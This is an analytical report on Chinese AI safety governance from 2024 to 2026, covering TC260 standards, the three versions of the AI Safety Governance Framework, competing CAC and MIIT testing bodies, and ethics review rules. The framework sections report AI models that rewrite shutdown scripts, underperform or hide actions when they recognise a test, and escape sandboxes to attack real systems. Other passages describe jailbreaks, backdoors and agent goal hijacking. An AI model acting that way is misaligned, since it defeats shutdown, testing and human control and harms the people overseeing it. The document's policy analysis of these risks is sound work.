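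In the general provisions in chapter 4 of the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. It told them to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk of people using generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

The sentence used the word "shall", but it was in chapter 4, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. Providers did not have to report on it, and none of the 31 risks in the appendix matched it. A company could have ignored the sentence and still received a perfect assessment. Removing it therefore did little to reduce protection in practice, but it took away an official reason to add such tests later.

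Neither the May 2024 draft nor the final standard gives a reason for the removal. Concordia AI noticed the change but did not explain it. The drafting notes that normally accompany a Chinese national standard may give the reason.

Cost is an unlikely motive, because the sentence required no test. A better clue is the draft's new overview, which describes the standard as dealing with issues that generative AI services "currently face" and so excludes long-term risks. The draft also follows China's formal rules for writing standards, and a general appeal for caution fits badly in a text made up of checkable requirements. Bargaining is also possible, but the draft leaves the list of drafting organisations blank, so it doesn't show who took part.

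TC260 may also have decided to treat these risks elsewhere. It published a voluntary risk framework in September 2024 and, in January 2025, a draft map of 24 current and future standards, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes. The map includes standards on misuse for cyberattacks and planned standards on loss of control, alignment and the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). One proposed guide would cover guardrails against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it. The subject had thus returned to TC260's plans three months before the final standard appeared without it.

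The 2025 standard does not require providers to test whether a model could help a hacker attack someone else. Its closest provisions concern attacks on the model itself. Providers must look for backdoors and monitor inputs for attempts to manipulate the model or steal data.

### The emergency-response guideline of 2025

On 22 September 2025, TC260 released a practice guideline on responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) summarises it. The guideline divides incidents into three types:

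- **Content security** covers harmful or illegal output.
- **Data security** covers leaks, tampering and poisoned training data.
- **Cyberattacks** include tampering with a model and denial of service, in which attackers overload a system.

Under the guideline, companies grade an incident on four levels according to the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the social harm. The most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The guideline asks companies to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. Companies may also have to suspend a service or retrain a model.

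The guideline covers frontier risk only briefly. Its examples of content incidents include an AI that shares techniques for cyberattacks, hacking or data theft, but it mentions no other dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and no loss of control. Treating hacking advice as forbidden content also fits the CAC's existing work better than creating a new category of dangerous capability would.

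Concordia AI argues that the procedures could later support a response to catastrophic risks, since companies will already have teams and reporting channels. This is plausible for misuse that causes visible damage, but less convincing for a model that evades its developers' control during an internal test. The grading depends on harm to services, business or society, so a serious warning sign that had not yet caused damage would probably receive a low grade.

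### Who tests the models

The CAC and the MIIT both have an interest in testing models. The CAC has the stronger legal position because it runs the filing system, and TC260 writes the test that companies must pass to complete a filing.

The MIIT has built a parallel set of institutions. In December 2024 it set up a technical committee for AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance. The committee's draft plan of March 2025 covers the security of infrastructure, data, models and applications. Concordia AI found that several of the planned standards touch on frontier risk, such as those on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its output) and agents. The committee expected to finish them in two to three years. It mainly writes industry standards, which rank below national ones.

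CAICT works through voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to maintain safety teams, test their models and support research on frontier safety. CAICT then asked them for details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and cited the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples to follow. These requests came closer to addressing frontier risk than anything in the CAC's compulsory test, but a company could decline them without losing permission to operate. In January 2026, CAICT wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that AI safety was becoming harder to test and that industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework (CAICT, 2026).

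A third MIIT body began working on AI testing in July 2026, when the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre started recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate. Its benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human review to examine false answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety limits.

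The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's list. This is probably not a coincidence, since the centre helped draft the 2025 standard. If the lists match, the MIIT's centre is offering a new way to measure the CAC's risks. Jailbreak tests would still be useful, because a model that resists jailbreaks is harder to misuse for any purpose.

The drafting lists also make it hard to describe the CAC and the MIIT as separate camps. The MIIT's China Electronics Standardization Institute is listed first among the drafters of both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard, and the CAC-linked CNCERT is listed second. An MPS institute and the NDRC's State Information Center also took part in both. CAICT is on neither list, which may reflect competition between the MIIT's own institutes as much as rivalry with the CAC. Technical bodies from the CAC and the MIIT worked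 together again on TC260's January 2026 draft guide to the security of AI applications.

Local governments have combined the two systems further. On 14 September 2026, a Shanghai testing centre launched a public platform guided by both the city's internet regulator and its economy and information commission, the local counterpart of the MIIT. According to the commission's announcement, the platform tests models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, and recognises prohibited output with at least 95 percent accuracy. It also checks AI labels, detects deepfakes and searches code for security flaws. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) reports that Beijing has its own centre.

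### Whether two testing systems cover more risks

So far the two systems mostly duplicate each other. The compulsory test, the Shanghai platform and apparently the MIIT's benchmark all focus on content, bias and accuracy. A company that passed all three would have good evidence that its chatbot rarely produces prohibited answers, but little evidence about whether the model could design a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack by itself.

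Competition between agencies could still widen the range of risks the standards cover. An agency that wants a larger role has a reason to take up a subject its rival has neglected, and both TC260 and the MIIT's committee have frontier topics in their plans. CAICT's questions to companies could also lead to test methods that a later standard might adopt.

This division of work leaves a gap in testing, however. The CAC's compulsory tests do not cover frontier risks, while the MIIT's institutions have more freedom to explore those risks but no comparable power to keep a model off the market. Each side can leave dangerous capabilities to a future standard, possibly one written by the other side. Bargaining theory predicts this result when no agency is responsible for a risk. The gap would narrow if the CAC's filing process included a test of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, whichever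 institute designed it.

A broader test may first become binding for AI agents. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved a project for a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications, according to a bulletin from China's national engineering centre for industrial control security. A mandatory standard binds companies directly, whereas the recommended standard of 2025 relies on the filing system to bind them. Agents can run code and use other software, so a security test for them could examine harmful actions as well as forbidden words.

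## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a voluntary guide that lists the risks of AI and suggests how developers, companies, users and regulators should respond. It covers frontier risk much more directly than the compulsory test for chatbots does. That coverage has grown since the first version. In 2024 TC260 warned that a future AI might compete with humans for control, and in 2026 it described models that had reportedly resisted shutdown and hidden their abilities. No company has to act on these warnings, which probably made them easier to publish.

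### Three versions in two years

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. The framework's stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles China had proposed to other governments in 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called it China's first framework of this kind and described its treatment of frontier risks as substantial.

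Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. TC260 released version 3.0 at a ceremony in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). All three releases took place during the annual national cybersecurity week, so their timing follows that event's schedule.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures, arranged by stage from research to daily use. For example, developers should be able to return a model to an earlier version, and companies should check outside tools for security flaws before deploying a system.

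*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines what changed between the first two versions of the framework. The table adds the Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control | Adds reported cases of models evading control and a warning about self-improving AI |
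| Open-weight models | No substantial discussion | Flaws spread to later models; criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A section of their own and an appendix |
| Risk grading | None | By intelligence, type of use and scale | Same three factors, with countermeasures to match the grade |
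| Body credited with organising the work | TC260 | CNCERT | TC260 |

### From a future scenario to reported cases

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces how the framework's loss-of-control scenario developed. In the first version, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. Version 2.0 kept the scenario but began it with a sudden, unexpected jump in intelligence, and also made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles.

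On its website, the CAC later published an expert's explanation that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. The CAC's decision to publish the first explanation suggests that it accepted the broad reading of the principle, though neither explanation is part of the framework.

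The practical advice in version 2.0 was more modest. TC260 recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and that developers build in "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. These measures depend on the system responding to human commands.

Version 3.0 questions that assumption. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes three kinds of incident, which TC260 takes from industry reports:

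- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down. They rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better assessment.
- Some models used flaws in a test environment to break out of it and intrude into real systems outside, in order to raise their test scores.

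TC260 concludes that such behaviour could defeat safety limits and human intervention, and that it makes safety tests less reliable. China's filing system depends on tests, so a chatbot that gave acceptable answers only when it recognised a test could pass the 2025 standard and behave differently with users.

The box names no companies or models. The third kind of incident resembles an intrusion in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, similarly got around the sandbox (an isolated test environment) that the UK's AI Security Institute had set up for it, according to The Straits Times.

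In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves or their successors, and that the process is speeding up. It says that whether its pace and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". TC260 now believes the process has begun, whereas two years earlier it described a danger it could not rule out. The preface does not recommend limiting research on recursive self-improvement.

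### Weapons and cyberattacks

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) identifies two ways AI could cause harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, and notes that TC260's framework recognises both. AI could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or it could escape its creators' control.

The framework's first version mentioned that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Version 2.0 warned of a loss of control over knowledge of these weapons and of missiles, and named extremist groups and terrorists as possible users. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

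To address this, TC260 proposed keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training. This would help only partly, because retrieval-augmented generation, which TC260 also identified as a route to the knowledge, lets a model look up documents while it answers. A user could therefore supply dangerous material that the developer had excluded from training.

The preface to version 3.0 concentrates on cyberattacks, harm that spreads from networks to the physical world, and AI self-improvement. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, but the statement of principles that follows calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, which would include weapons of mass destruction.

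Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks in much more detail, in a three-part section. First, AI lets people without technical skill launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Second, it weakens defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples of malicious software. Third, an agent may decide by itself to attack another system in order to complete a legitimate task. TC260 says this could cause large incidents without warning, and devotes a second box to it.

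The detail on cyberattacks fits TC260's job. The committee can present an AI that breaks into computers as part of its existing field, but it has no comparable claim to pathogens. The framework therefore covers frontier risks most fully where they overlap with the CAC's established work, as bargaining theory would predict.

### Open-weight models

Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that a flaw in such a model could pass to every product built on it, and that open weights would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Its only proposal was that assessments pay more attention to how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

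In version 3.0, TC260 identified two problems with open models that are harder to solve, namely that users can remove or weaken the safeguards and that the developer cannot send a repair to every copy. But it also criticised closed models, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves, because their safety rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. This even-handed treatment suits Chinese developers, which have competed largely by publishing their models.

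Version 3.0 also sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models, according to the presenter of a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). As he described them, these "red lines" apply to people who download models, not to developers' decisions to publish them. They have no legal force of their own. The guest, Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued that safety requirements should increase with a project's risk and would not hold back innovation.

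### Agents

Agents are the main addition in version 3.0. In the same interview, also published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen said that large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025. Their online actions could now affect the physical world, so TC260 gave agents and robots separate sections.

TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** An agent may have more access than it needs, or an attacker may steal its login details.
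- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent may misunderstand its task, or an attacker may replace its goal with another.
- **Use of tools.** A tool or plug-in may feed the agent false data or take over what it does.
- **Memory.** An agent may store false or poisoned information, or someone may steal what it remembers.

An appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents. It is nine pages long in the Chinese text, longer than the appendices on risk grading and trustworthy AI combined.

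Agents have also changed what "loss of control" usually means in Chinese documents. Version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control gives uncontrolled behaviour by agents as its leading example. That covers an office assistant that deletes the wrong files as well as a system that resists shutdown. This usage makes standards easier to write, because a company can test whether an agent exceeds its permissions but can hardly test whether a future model will seek power. But companies and regulators may deal with the ordinary failures and consider the whole problem solved.

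### Innovation as the first priority

All three versions keep a sentence that makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing safety risks the starting point and goal of governance, so each side of a dispute can quote half of it. In version 3.0, TC260 recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. It also promises prompt measures against risks to the public, national security and human survival.

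Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both its rhetoric and its practice. They thought detailed work on risks and countermeasures might still give substance to talk of safety that had been mostly symbolic. Version 3.0 supports both parts of this judgement, since it contains the frankest account of frontier risk in the series but still puts development ahead of risk.

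The sentence also helps the CAC, because an economic agency that wants to object to the framework must explain why a text that puts innovation first would threaten innovation. The documents do not show whether the wording is a concession to such agencies or the party's standard language on development and security.

### The bodies credited with each version

The CAC guided the work on the framework but credited a different organisation with drafting each version. TC260 led the first version and collected opinions from the AI community. In its announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC credits CNCERT with organising research institutes and companies, and describes the result as a TC260 technical document.

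According to the announcement of version 3.0 in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 organised the work, and the participants included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which is the CAC's research institute, and the CAC's data and technology support centre. The announcement describes the other participants only as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies, so it does not show whether CNCERT took part again.

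These changes suggest that the CAC has kept responsibility for frontier risk within its own organisation. That responsibility moved from an emergency centre that handles network attacks to bodies that study policy and support the regulator directly. No NDRC or MIIT institute appears by name in the announcement, although such institutes helped write the compulsory test standard.

The names listed in an announcement are weak evidence of who did the work. Version 2.0 drew on many of China's leading government-linked technical organisations, along with research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Experts from other ministries' institutes may therefore have taken part, as they have in CAC rules.

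CAICT, the MIIT's institute, published its own "AI safety framework" in 2022, two years before TC260's, and built on it in a January 2026 report. The CAC therefore appears to control the official framework but not the whole field of AI safety.

### Why a voluntary text could go further

The framework avoids most of the points at which another agency could block a binding rule. It creates no fines or filing duties and gives no agency new powers, so it doesn't need a basis in a specific law or other ministries' signatures. An industry ministry loses little when TC260 writes that a future AI might seek power, but it would have much more reason to object if the CAC required every developer to prove that its model would not seek power.

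Geopolitechs observes that the CAC became more cautious about issuing new binding rules after the generative AI rule, and that it uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. On this view, the framework lets the CAC establish itself as the expert on a subject before anyone decides which agency should regulate it. That would put the CAC in a strong position if binding duties followed.

Other agencies might have some reason to resist even a voluntary text. Wen called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators could use to measure companies, though it is not compulsory. He expected companies that followed it to gain customers' trust. If inspectors began to treat the framework as a measure of good conduct, its recommendations would start to cost companies money. Companies helped draft the framework, which may have kept the recommendations acceptable to them.

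The framework could mention frontier risk because it imposes no duties, but this does not explain why TC260 wanted to mention it or why the text became more explicit each year. Changes in technology are part of the reason. For instance, the cases of models escaping their test environments had become prominent by the time TC260 wrote version 3.0. The leadership's statements may account for the rest.

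### Whether the leadership set the direction

At the Third Plenum in July 2024, the Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system in the same sentence as it called for stronger cybersecurity. The first framework appeared less than two months later. The plenum's decision gave TC260 a clear reason to write about AI safety, and the mention of cybersecurity favoured the CAC's claim to the subject. But the decision did not mention loss of control or weapons, so it cannot explain why TC260 included them.

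Senior leaders then became more specific. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI reported that he compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody could accelerate with confidence. At a Politburo study session in April, Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

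In July 2026 Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He warned there that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to coordinate on AI, and it chose statements that show China's willingness to do so. The Reuters report confirms the central point, that Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control.

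The timeline shows what each text added.

| Date | Text | Addition on control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | An AI safety supervision system |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | A scenario in which AI competes with humans for control |
| April 2025 | Xi at the Politburo session | Systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A principle of preventing loss of control |
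| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Measures against loss of control, together with the systems named in April 2025 |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | The wording of the Shanghai speech, applied to agents |

Version 3.0 clearly followed the leadership. Its principle on loss of control lists the same items, in the same order, that Xi had listed in Shanghai: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevention of abuse and malicious use, and human control.

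In earlier versions of the framework, TC260 described a struggle for control almost two years before the Shanghai speech and adopted the principle of preventing loss of control ten months before it. The specific concern therefore seems to have come from experts around the CAC, after the Third Plenum had given them a general mandate. Xi's speech later gave it political authority. Leaders could have given private instructions first, but the public record fits Sheehan's account of ideas moving back and forth between experts and officials.

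Leadership support and the lack of opposition probably reinforced each other. Once Xi had spoken, other agencies could hardly object to the principle, but they could still object to a particular duty on cost grounds because he had not said what developers must do.

The leadership also set a limit on the concern. In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies called for slower development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. Later that month, Xi repeated in Washington that AI must stay under human control. The Chinese and American governments agreed to hold talks and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

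Diplomacy may also explain some of the framework's language. The day after version 3.0 appeared, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the new framework as evidence that China took AI risks seriously, according to the financial news service Yicai. He did not discuss biological weapons.

Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility for version 2.0 and concluded that the framework was aimed mainly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. TC260 had released it at a domestic event instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. The same reasoning applies to version 3.0, which also came out during cybersecurity week, though Xi's visit later that month gave it a larger foreign audience.

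### The CAC's warnings of September 2026

Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, the CAC issued a similar warning under its own name. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, listed five groups of AI risks. This is the bureau that seems to have written the strict 2023 draft on generative AI. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives the list:

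- **Technical weakness.** Developers cannot fully explain or predict what their models do, and small changes to an input can produce errors.
- **Leaps in capability.** Some frontier models have become much better at finding software flaws, and "extreme loss-of-control risks" have appeared.
- **Agents.** Programs such as OpenClaw, which became popular in early 2026, can control a user's whole computer, and attackers can turn them into spies.
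- **Misuse.** AI can spread illegal content, lower the barriers to sensitive research and reduce demand for labour.
- **"Technological hegemony".** Unnamed countries restrict exports, publish false test reports about foreign models and spread their values through training data.

Wang supported the warning about loss of control by telling reporters that several large technology companies had disclosed recent incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes during safety tests and attacked real systems. An official of China's main AI regulator thus presented loss of control as a current problem, although none of the agency's binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI describe it that way.

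The warning on biology was weaker. Wang said AI lowered the barriers to entering fields with high ethical risks, such as biology and genetics, and might lead to research that crossed ethical limits. According to the published account, Wang did not mention weapons. Concordia AI put the remark in the headline of its next briefing, but version 2.0 had already expressed the same ethical concern a year earlier, and it also contained a separate, much more direct warning about biological weapons.

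Other official texts also cover AI risks unevenly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* found that China's arms control white paper discussed the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but did not address how AI might help with biological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks.

The fifth item on Wang's list could complicate the others. The CAC accepts reports of foreign models escaping control but accuses foreign countries of inventing test results to discredit their rivals. The British finding about Kimi K3 had appeared only weeks earlier. If the CAC treated such findings as propaganda, it would lose a useful source of evidence about Chinese models.

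The CAC is no longer the only security-minded agency to show interest in frontier models. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Chen called for stronger AI security in general, but he was concerned with the threat foreign models pose to China. That concern supports spending on defence but not necessarily tests for Chinese developers.

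### What has become a standard

TC260 began to turn the framework into standards with a draft map of standards in January 2025, four months after the first version. By that October it had finished standards on labelling AI-generated content, so the first part of the framework to become standards was closely related to the CAC's established work on content.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the principles for grading risk among the main changes in the second version. Ten days after that version appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading scheme as still general and rather bureaucratic, but TC260 wants regulators in each industry to adapt it. A high grade could eventually support stricter duties for very capable models, even those with few users.

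TC260's working group on AI safety, WG9, gives the subject a more permanent place than the framework does. A working group has members, projects and a reason to keep producing standards, whereas an annual framework is updated only if someone decides to update it. In bargaining terms, AI safety now has an advocate inside the standards system, though one that still cannot issue binding rules.

The committee's most detailed work on agents is a 90-page report from 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises it. The report examines four agent abilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, with countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread from one system to another.

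The report also recommends limits on what an agent may do on its own and ways for people to intervene in a running system. Concordia AI sees these measures as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. They would help against a model that exceeded its instructions, but the research report, like the framework, is not binding.

The subject moved closer to regulation in May 2026, when the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines call on developers to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by agents. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and reserve the final decision for the user. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates the document's title as "implementation opinions", which makes it a normative document rather than a binding rule.

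The opinions open by stating that they implement the AI+ programme and promote the "innovative development" of agents. The agencies therefore placed the language on loss of control inside a plan to spread the technology. This may have been a compromise needed to issue a joint text, or the agencies may have agreed that businesses would not use agents they could not control. Either way, the opinions show that several agencies would accept the wording in a joint document, which the framework alone could not have shown. The project for a mandatory standard on agents, approved that July, could make the wording binding.

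In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, proposed as a next step combining companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Li also wanted tests to change as the technology did. Companies write their own test questions under the present filing system, and spot checks would address that weakness.

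Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said the most urgent gaps in testing concerned polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Stronger safeguards would make many kinds of misuse harder. But he did not mention tests for help with weapons, for hidden abilities or for resistance to shutdown, although version 3.0 describes the last two.

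The order of this work may reflect a judgement about which risks are likely, as well as bureaucratic interest. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That assessment came before the incidents of summer 2026. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. TC260 could address that problem sooner, with methods it already knows.

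## The ethics review rules and their move from the science ministry to the industry ministry

China's ethics review rules require organisations to examine a project's ethical risks before it goes ahead. They cover AI research and development, which the 2023 rule on generative AI excludes. The science ministry (MOST) built the review system for all of science, and in April 2026 the industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued a version for AI. Bargaining theory predicts that an industry ministry will soften duties such as setting up an ethics committee, but the final text made that duty firmer than it was in the draft.

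### From principles to compulsory reviews

MOST's expert committee on AI first issued two non-binding texts, a set of principles in 2019 and a set of ethical norms in 2021. The norms (*新一代人工智能伦理规范*) contain six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

The science ministry was also planning ethics reviews for every field of science. CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) translates the ministry's July 2021 draft, under which organisations working on AI, life sciences or medicine would have to set up ethics committees. The draft also proposed specialist and regional review centres.

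The general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022. According to CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), it kept the committees and the centres but gave the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, whose secretariat MOST runs, a weaker role. The commission would guide and coordinate, rather than serve as the highest regulatory body for science ethics as the draft had proposed. Other ministries had reason to prefer the weaker wording because it left them freer in their own fields.

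The 2022 opinions also ban research that endangers public, biological or ecological security. The ban is broad enough to cover work on a dangerous pathogen, and perhaps an AI model built to help with it, but the opinions contain no method for recognising such research in advance.

In September 2023 the MOST and nine other bodies turned the opinions into a procedure, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The signatories included the MIIT and the science committee of the Central Military Commission, but not the CAC or the NDRC. Article 4 requires organisations working on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the measures do not define.

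An annex to the Chinese text of the 2023 measures lists seven activities that need a second review by outside experts. Four concern biology or medicine, such as creating new species or altering human reproductive cells. The other three concern AI or systems that join people to machines.

### How the two ministries divided the work

The industry ministry (MIIT) published the draft AI measures in August 2025, two years after the party narrowed the role of the science ministry (MOST). Under Article 29, MOST still guides science ethics nationally, while MIIT leads on AI ethics. The two ministries jointly publish the list of AI activities that need a second review, whereas MOST published the 2023 list alone. MOST also set up the national platform where organisations register their committees, and it must share the AI records with other departments.

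This division was already in the draft, so the ministries probably settled it before August 2025. The public record does not show whether MOST gave up the lead willingly. Official accounts stress continuity. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes an expert, Wei Yiming, who called the measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics system.

The draft came from eleven bodies, and ten signed the final text. The education ministry joined, while the culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out. The CAC moved from second to eighth in the list that GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* reproduces. Protocol may explain the move, because the draft used the CAC's party name and the final text used its state name.

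The MIIT issued the measures by notice, whereas agencies issue departmental rules by order. The measures are therefore probably a normative document rather than a departmental rule, and penalties depend on the laws that the measures cite.

### How a review works

The steps below follow the Chinese text of the 2026 measures, which refers to the 2023 measures for some details.

1. **Application.** The head of a project applies to the organisation's ethics committee if the work may create risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The application describes the algorithms, data, tests and intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
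2. **Choice of procedure.** An ordinary review needs a meeting of at least five members, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Two members can handle a project that is no riskier than daily life, or a small change to an approved project. An emergency review should take no more than 72 hours.
3. **Examination.** The committee considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.
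4. **Decision.** The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The applicant can appeal within three working days.
5. **Second review.** If the project is on the list, a local authority or a ministry convenes at least five outside experts to check the committee's opinion. They also have 30 days, and the committee must base its final decision on their view.
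6. **Follow-up.** The committee checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months if they are on the list. It can suspend or end a project whose risks have changed.

Three kinds of development need the second review, according to the annex in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
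- algorithms, apps and systems that can mobilise the public or guide its opinions
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

The MIIT and its partners copied all three items from the MOST's 2023 list. The second item resembles the CAC's trigger for algorithm filings, although the CAC did not sign the 2023 measures.

An organisation can send a project to an outside service centre if it has no committee or its committee lacks the expertise. Local governments and ministries may set up these centres within existing organisations. The centres can carry out either kind of review, train staff and advise companies.

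### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft is from CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The last column is inferred from each body's interests.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committees (Art. 9) | Compulsory for organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Compulsory as Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires | MOST, whose rule this restores |
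| Service centres (Art. 11) | First reviews, training and advice | Adds second reviews; no centre may do both reviews of one project | Service centres |
| Risk assessment (Art. 12) | Covers intended use, misuse and abuse | Covers expected use; adds monitoring and early warning | Developers |
| Privacy (Art. 15) | Not a separate subject of review | A separate subject | Users |
| Penalties (Art. 32) | Names only the law on scientific progress | Also names the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws | CAC, MPS |
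| Detailed rules by ministries and local authorities (Art. 34) | Required | Optional | Ministries, local authorities |

Concordia AI translates the phrase deleted from Article 9 as "where conditions permit". The philosopher Dai Yibin quoted the original Chinese, 有条件的单位 ("units that have the conditions"), in the Xinmin Evening News in October 2025. A company without a committee could have cited the phrase and argued that it lacked the money or staff for one.

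The deletion did not make committees compulsory for every organisation. Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires one only for organisations that do research in sensitive areas, although Geopolitechs writes that all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI must have one. Article 12 of the final text also still provides for organisations without a committee, which in practice must arrange a review but can pay someone else to do it.

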